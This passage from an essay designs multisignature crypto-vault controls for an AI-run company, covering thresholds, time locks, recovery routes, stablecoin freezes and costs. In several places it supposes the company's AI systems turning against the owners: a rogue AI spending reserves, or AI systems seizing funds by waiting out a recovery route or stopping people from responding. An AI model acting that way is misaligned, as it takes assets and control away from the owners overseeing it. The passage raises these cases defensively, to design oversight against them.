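Independent outsiders can also misuse their power. Suppose the company owes $2 million in wages on Friday and its vault has a 5-of-5 rule. Any one outsider could demand $100,000 for a signature, and the company might pay because missing payroll would cost more. Duflo and colleagues raise a similar concern about auditors, who could charge a factory as much as it was willing to pay to avoid a bad report. The fixed fee in their experiment served partly to protect the factories.

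Other abuses are harder to spot. A law firm might delay a payment that would help a competitor of one of its other clients, or refuse every investment it considers unwise and so end up running the company. Such abuse is unlikely in the 3-of-5 vault, where one outsider can't block a payment alone, but the risk increases if the owners take keys away from the company or raise the threshold.

Too much liability can make even a well-meaning key holder refuse valid requests. Suppose the law firm would owe $10 million for approving a bad payment, and one request in 1,000 is bad. If the firm couldn't tell good requests from bad ones, each approval would cost it $10,000 on average, while a refusal would cost nothing, so it would refuse nearly everything. The contract should make the firm liable for skipping a required check, but not for a fraud it missed after checking properly.

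The owners can also require written reasons for a refusal within, say, two working days, and let an independent arbitrator replace a holder who has abused the veto. The company can present its case to the arbitrator but shouldn't choose the replacement. Meanwhile, it can pay small bills from the wallets its agents already control. The company should request wages and other large payments with known dates a few weeks early, to leave time to settle any dispute.

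## How should keys, delays and recovery be arranged, and at what cost?

Even a willing key holder can't approve a payment after losing the key. Every threshold therefore trades the risk that a thief gathers enough keys against the risk that the owners can't. Suppose that in any year a thief has a 2% chance of stealing each of a vault's five keys, and each holder has a 5% chance of losing theirs for good, perhaps in a fire. If all these events are independent, the yearly risks are:

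| Rule | A thief gets a quorum | The owners are locked out for good | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% | 9.6% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.38% | 0.003% | 0.39% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0078% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0000003% | 23% | 23% |

The lock-out column uses the same formula as the theft column but counts lost keys. Losing n − t + 1 keys locks the vault. For a 3-of-5 rule, that is three keys, so the probability of a lock-out is 10 · 0.05³ · 0.95² + 5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%.

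The 3-of-5 rule has the lowest total risk. Requiring a fourth signature would remove nearly all of the remaining 1 in 13,000 risk of theft, but it would raise the risk of lock-out to 1 in 44. Owners might still choose four if they would rather lose the money than let a thief or a rogue AI system use it, since nobody can spend assets that are locked up.

The table assumes that the owners replace lost keys every year. If nobody checked for ten years, each key would have a 40% chance of being lost, and a 3-of-5 vault would have a 32% chance of being locked. Yearly checks reduce the ten-year risk of lock-out to about 1.2%, and monthly checks reduce it to about 0.009%. Asking each holder to sign a harmless test message every month therefore reduces this risk more than lowering the threshold to two, without making theft easier.

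### A formula for the best threshold

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the threshold that minimizes an owner's expected loss:

L = V·(1 − p) + ½·V·p·q

V is the value of the coins, p is the chance that the owner can gather enough signatures, and q is the chance that a thief can. In the model, an owner who can't gather enough loses all the coins. If both can, each has an even chance of getting them.

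Both chances fall as the threshold rises. With τ for the fraction of keys required (0.6 for a 3-of-5 rule), the model sets p = 1 − (a/2)·τ² and q = 1 − (b/2)·τ². The number a describes how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner, and b how quickly it shuts out the thief. The best fraction is then

τ* = √((b − a)/(a·b))

Ray and Saraswathi's illustration uses a = 1 and b = 2.5, which gives a τ* of about 0.77, so the best rule for five keys would be 4-of-5. But they chose these curves to make the algebra work and didn't measure them, and the owner has a 30% chance of lock-out even at the best threshold. The illustration is therefore a poor reason to choose 4-of-5 for a real vault.

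Ray and Saraswathi also conclude that owners should raise the threshold when they protect their keys better against either theft or loss. The five-key calculation supports this only for loss. Cutting the yearly risk of losing a key from 5% to 0.1% raises the best rule from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5, but cutting the risk of theft from 2% to 0.1% instead lowers it to 2-of-5. The results for theft differ because a larger b in the study's formula makes each increase in the threshold stop more thefts, whereas safer keys in the five-key calculation leave fewer thefts to stop. The five-key calculation is the better guide here because it counts actual keys.

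The study also treats p and q as independent. A reader objected that they can't be, in the discussion under an online summary also titled *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, and the reply conceded the point. For example, a spare copy of a key makes lock-out less likely and theft more likely.

The threshold can also change over time. In one of the study's examples, three executives hold a company's bitcoin under a 2-of-3 rule. After a year any one of them can spend it, and after five years the chairman can. Ray and Saraswathi find that a falling threshold works best when the owner's and the thief's chances both fall over time. If the thief's chances grow fast enough, the threshold should rise instead. For an AI-run company, it is safer to assume that the thief's chances grow, because the company learns more about its outside key holders every year. If the threshold fell on a fixed date,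 the company could also wait until then instead of persuading anyone.

### Time locks and cancellation

A time lock gives holders who didn't approve a transfer a chance to stop it:

1. A quorum approves the transfer. The contract announces the amount, the recipient and the earliest payment date, but keeps the money.
2. During the wait, a smaller group of holders can cancel.
3. If nobody cancels, anyone can trigger the payment once the date arrives.

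The cancelling group can be smaller than the approving group because a cancellation can't move money. If any c of the n holders can cancel, a group that wants to force through a transfer needs at least n − c + 1 members, so that fewer than c remain outside it.

Suppose three of five holders must approve a transfer, and any two can cancel it during a time lock. Three colluders can approve a theft, but the other two holders can cancel it, so the colluders need a fourth. A 4-of-5 rule would also require a fourth colluder, but its yearly risk of lock-out is 2.3%. With the 3-of-5 rule and time lock, the risk stays at 0.12%, because a lost key can't cancel a transfer.

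If three holders are colluding, the extra protection works only if both of the others notice the announcement. If each has a 10% chance of missing it, there is an 81% chance that both notice. Automatic alerts that each fail 1% of the time raise that to 98%, provided that the two alerts don't rely on the same service. Each holder should therefore run its own monitor, separate from the company's systems, and test that alerts reach a person quickly, which Chainflip's first warning failed to do.

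The holders also have to watch the announcements rather than the balance, because with a time lock the balance doesn't change until it's too late to cancel. Bybit's executives realized something was wrong when the ether was already gone. The wait has to be long enough to notice an announcement, check it and get a cancellation onto the ledger. If a firm looks for announcements every 12 hours, needs eight hours to check one and allows an hour for the network, a 24-hour wait leaves three hours to spare. It may leave none if the announcement comes on a Friday evening.

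Changes to the signers, the threshold or the delay itself need the longest wait. Suppose payments wait a week, but three holders can shorten that delay with one day's notice. A thief with three keys could announce the change on Monday and take the money on Tuesday. A change of holders could also remove the people who would have cancelled the next payment.

### Delay vaults on Bitcoin and Ethereum

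Bitcoin developers use "vault" to mean a wallet that delays withdrawals and has an escape route. OpenSats' *Vaults* explains that the delay gives the owner time to respond if a key is stolen.

*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) describes a vault that needs no change to Bitcoin. The owner's devices sign two transactions in advance and then delete the signing keys. One transaction releases coins to an everyday wallet after a delay. The other can interrupt that release and send the coins to a recovery wallet, whose keys the owner almost never uses. A thief who steals the signed transactions can start the delay but can't change where the coins go.

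A thief who controls the everyday wallet could still wait for a normal withdrawal. Swambo and colleagues therefore divide the coins among many vaults and open them at a limited rate. If $20 million is split equally among 40 vaults and the owner opens one at a time, the thief gets at most $500,000 before the owner can react. But the owner has to fix the amounts in advance, and *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) notes that both the owner's needs and the price of bitcoin can change quickly. Existing signing devices also may not support the design.

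If Bitcoin's rules changed, the network could enforce the two routes without anyone having to delete keys. O'Beirne and Sanders (2023) proposed new script instructions for this in *BIP 345*. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *OP VAULT*, they stopped promoting that proposal in May 2025 in favour of BIP 443, a more general one that would also allow vaults.

*Risk Framework for Bitcoin Custody Operation with the Revault Protocol* (Swambo and Poinsot, 2021) describes a design for organizations in which all the stakeholders guard the coins together and a few managers spend them after a delay. Before the stakeholders sign the transaction that lets the managers start a withdrawal, they sign another that can cancel it and give that one to automatic monitors called watchtowers. The managers must show the watchtowers each planned payment. Servers run by the stakeholders must also sign the payment, which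 stops the managers from substituting a different one after the delay.

An AI-run company might want the managers' role, since payments would then go ahead unless an outsider objected. That could work for modest amounts, but it would be dangerous for the reserves because a missed alert would have the same effect as an approval.

On Ethereum, a contract can hold the coins and enforce the delay. In *Phoenix*, Kirstein, Grossman and colleagues (2021) built one with two kinds of keys. Everyday keys request withdrawals and can cancel only their own requests. Keys in safer storage can cancel any request, add new keys and remove everyday ones. If a thief steals an everyday key, the owner can remove it, which also cancels all its pending requests.

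The theft of a safer key is harder to deal with, because the thief and the owner can then keep cancelling each other's withdrawals. The owner would have to catch every withdrawal the thief attempts and pay a fee to cancel it. Phoenix lets the owner end this by locking the contract until a date that nobody can bring forward, which keeps the money from the thief but may also keep it from the owner for years.

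Kirstein and colleagues used software to check their code and found a bug in an early version. An attacker could have requested more money than the contract held, let the delay run out, and taken new deposits as soon as they arrived. They fixed it by making the contract reject such requests.

Divided keys can also slow down an emergency response. Binance (2026) reports that its Ethereum hot wallet used MPC, so no single key could immediately revoke the attackers' authorizations. A contract that lets one or two holders stop payments without waiting for the full quorum avoids this problem.

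### Recovery

The simplest protection against lock-out is a spare key. Adding a sixth key to the 3-of-5 vault, without changing the threshold, cuts the yearly risk of lock-out from 0.12% to 0.009% and roughly doubles the risk of theft to 0.015%. If each of the five holders instead copied its key, and each copy carried the same risks as the original, lock-out would almost never happen, but the risk of theft would rise to 0.058%. The sixth key is the better choice, as long as someone independent of the company holds it.

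Even a poorly protected key can help. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) calculates the best way to combine keys of different quality. When ordinary keys each had a 1% risk of loss and a 1% risk of leaking, adding two keys that couldn't be lost but had a 30% risk of leaking cut the chance of failure to about a tenth of what it was. Owners of an AI-run company should be cautious about this result, because a key that leaks easily may leak to the company's own systems.

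If one or two holders in a 3-of-5 vault lose their keys, the others still have a quorum and can replace the lost keys. If three keys are lost, recovery is possible only through a route that needs fewer keys, and a thief with that many keys can use it too. If any two holders can appoint new holders after a week, for example, the vault is effectively 2-of-5 with a week's delay, whatever its main threshold.

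A safer route lets two holders move the assets only to one address fixed in advance, such as a second vault with different key holders. The move should take effect only after a long wait, during which any two other holders can cancel it. If three of the five keys are lost, the two remaining holders can complete the move because no one else can cancel it. If a thief steals two keys, any two of the other three holders can stop the move. Even if they didn't, the thief would still have to break into the second vault to take the assets.

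The recovery route also needs its own spare keys. Bitcoin Magazine points out that losing a key required to start a recovery makes that route unusable.

The same method can handle inheritance. Kirstein and colleagues suggest giving heirs keys that can request a withdrawal. The owner can cancel the request while alive, but after the owner's death nobody will cancel it and the withdrawal will go through. In an AI-run company, this kind of arrangement should transfer the assets to the owners' heirs or a court-appointed trustee. If it transferred them to the company, its AI systems could gain control of the reserves by waiting for a long period in which nobody responds, or by preventing people from responding.

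### Issuers that can freeze tokens

The issuer of a token can often stop it from moving, even when the vault's own rules would allow the transfer. Binance says about $2.85 billion of the roughly $6.34 billion stolen from it was frozen or intercepted. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues the dollar token USDT, froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft. Circle, which issues USDC, froze $823 million three minutes later.

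Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them, and the attackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. However, a committee with emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, took back 8,426 ether that the attackers had left there. To avoid a freeze, the thieves also accepted a loss of more than 12% when they exchanged $325 million of USDT for about $285 million of ether, according to *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026). Within weeks of the Bybit theft, which was almost all ether, victims and their helpers had frozen only about 3% of the stolen assets.

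Critics object that an issuer's power to freeze tokens is itself central control. Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, report that Tether's and Circle's main tokens make up 86% of all stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a steady value. They write that critics fault Tether for freezing some funds but not others, and that customers say it sometimes charges a fee to return money. Until recently, Circle acted only on a court order, which could come too late. Santi (2026), in *Crypto*, calls such freezes private justice with no judge and no deadline, and says issuers earn interest on the frozen money. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that not all the frozen wallets belonged to the hackers.

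As critics point out, an issuer can block a payment that all five key holders want. But the owners of an AI-run company may welcome another outside party that can stop its payments. They shouldn't rely on the issuer to do so, because one that responds to a widely publicized theft within an hour may ignore a quiet dispute over a transfer with valid signatures. Owners can limit the harm from a wrongful freeze by dividing the reserves between issuers and keeping some in ether or bitcoin, which nobody can freeze, even to recover stolen funds.

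### An arrangement for an AI-run company

Suppose an AI-run company has $20 million in reserves, with $8 million in each of two dollar tokens and $4 million in ether. Every month it makes small payments for data and computing totaling $60,000, pays 400 supplier invoices totaling $2 million, and makes two larger transfers of about $500,000 each.

The company's AI systems prepare all the payments but hold none of the five vault keys. A custody firm, a law firm, an accounting firm, a trust company and the owners' representative hold one each. A smart contract enforces these rules:

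| Action | Who approves | Wait | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments by AI agents, up to $5,000 a day in total | Nobody | None | Any one holder |
| Monthly refill of the agents' wallet, up to a balance of $75,000 | Two holders | One day | Any two holders |
| Invoices from approved suppliers, up to $600,000 a week in total | Two holders | One day | Any two holders |
| Any other payment from the reserves | Three holders | Three days | Any two holders |
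| Moving everything to the recovery vault | Two holders | 14 days | Any two holders |
| Changing a holder, threshold, limit, delay or approved supplier | Three holders | 30 days | Any two holders |

The AI systems can withdraw their own requests, so they can correct mistakes, but they can't complete a quorum. If they acted against the owners, they could take at most $75,000 before needing an outsider's approval.

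Two careless or dishonest holders could release up to $600,000 a week through the invoice route and empty the vault in 34 weeks, so the other three holders should review the invoice totals every week. The limit makes the lower threshold reasonable. On the earlier assumptions, a thief has a 0.38% chance per year of getting two keys. With $600,000 at stake, the expected loss is about $2,300 a year, compared with $77,000 if two keys could release the full $20 million.

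Any two holders can also suspend a key they think has been stolen, without waiting 30 days to replace it. A suspended key can no longer approve payments, but it can still help cancel them. Otherwise three dishonest holders could suspend the keys of the two honest ones and then pay themselves, and the honest holders couldn't cancel the payment.

### What would it cost?

The routine costs might look like this:

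| Cost | Assumptions | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the keys | Five holders at $20,000 each | $100,000 |
| Checking invoices | Five minutes each, two reviewers, $200 an hour | $160,000 |
| Checking larger transfers | Four hours each, three reviewers, $200 an hour | $58,000 |
| Network fees | 60 transactions a month at $5 each | $4,000 |
| Money kept waiting | 5% a year on delayed payments | $8,000 |
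| Total | | $330,000 |

Checking makes up two thirds of the total cost, while the delays cost very little in interest. A delayed payment needs at least two network transactions, one to announce it and one to carry it out, but the company can combine many invoices in one batch.

The total is 1.65% of the reserves, so the arrangement pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of losing the whole $20 million by at least 1.65 percentage points. Owners who think the risk is much smaller should buy less protection. For example, having one holder check each invoice instead of two could save up to $80,000 a year. A company with $2 million in reserves and the same workload would need a reduction of 16.5 percentage points, so it would probably do better with three holders and a 2-of-3 rule.

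Missed trades could cost more than everything in the table. If the price of ether fell 10% during the three-day wait, the company would lose $400,000 on its $4 million. A dollar token can lose value quickly too, as StablR's did. The owners could let three holders approve exchanges between a few listed tokens with a one-hour wait, provided the contract limits the loss on each exchange and returns the proceeds to the vault. This would reduce the cost of waiting but leave almost no time to cancel a bad exchange. A company whose main business is trading its reserves would still find this too slow, and would have to keep a separate trading account that it could afford to lose.

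Deadlock is less likely, but its cost is harder to estimate. The recovery route reduces the yearly risk of permanent lock-out from 0.12% to 0.003%, because it needs only two surviving keys. But a thief with two stolen keys, or two stubborn key holders, could cancel every large payment and every attempt to replace those keys, and demand a ransom. The chance of a thief stealing two keys in a year is 0.38%.

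The owners can limit this by making it harder to cancel the same rule change repeatedly. After two cancellations, the third attempt could go through unless three holders object. Two hostile holders could then delay their replacement for at most about 90 days. The drawback is that three captured holders could eventually outvote two honest ones, who would have those 90 days to ask a court to intervene.
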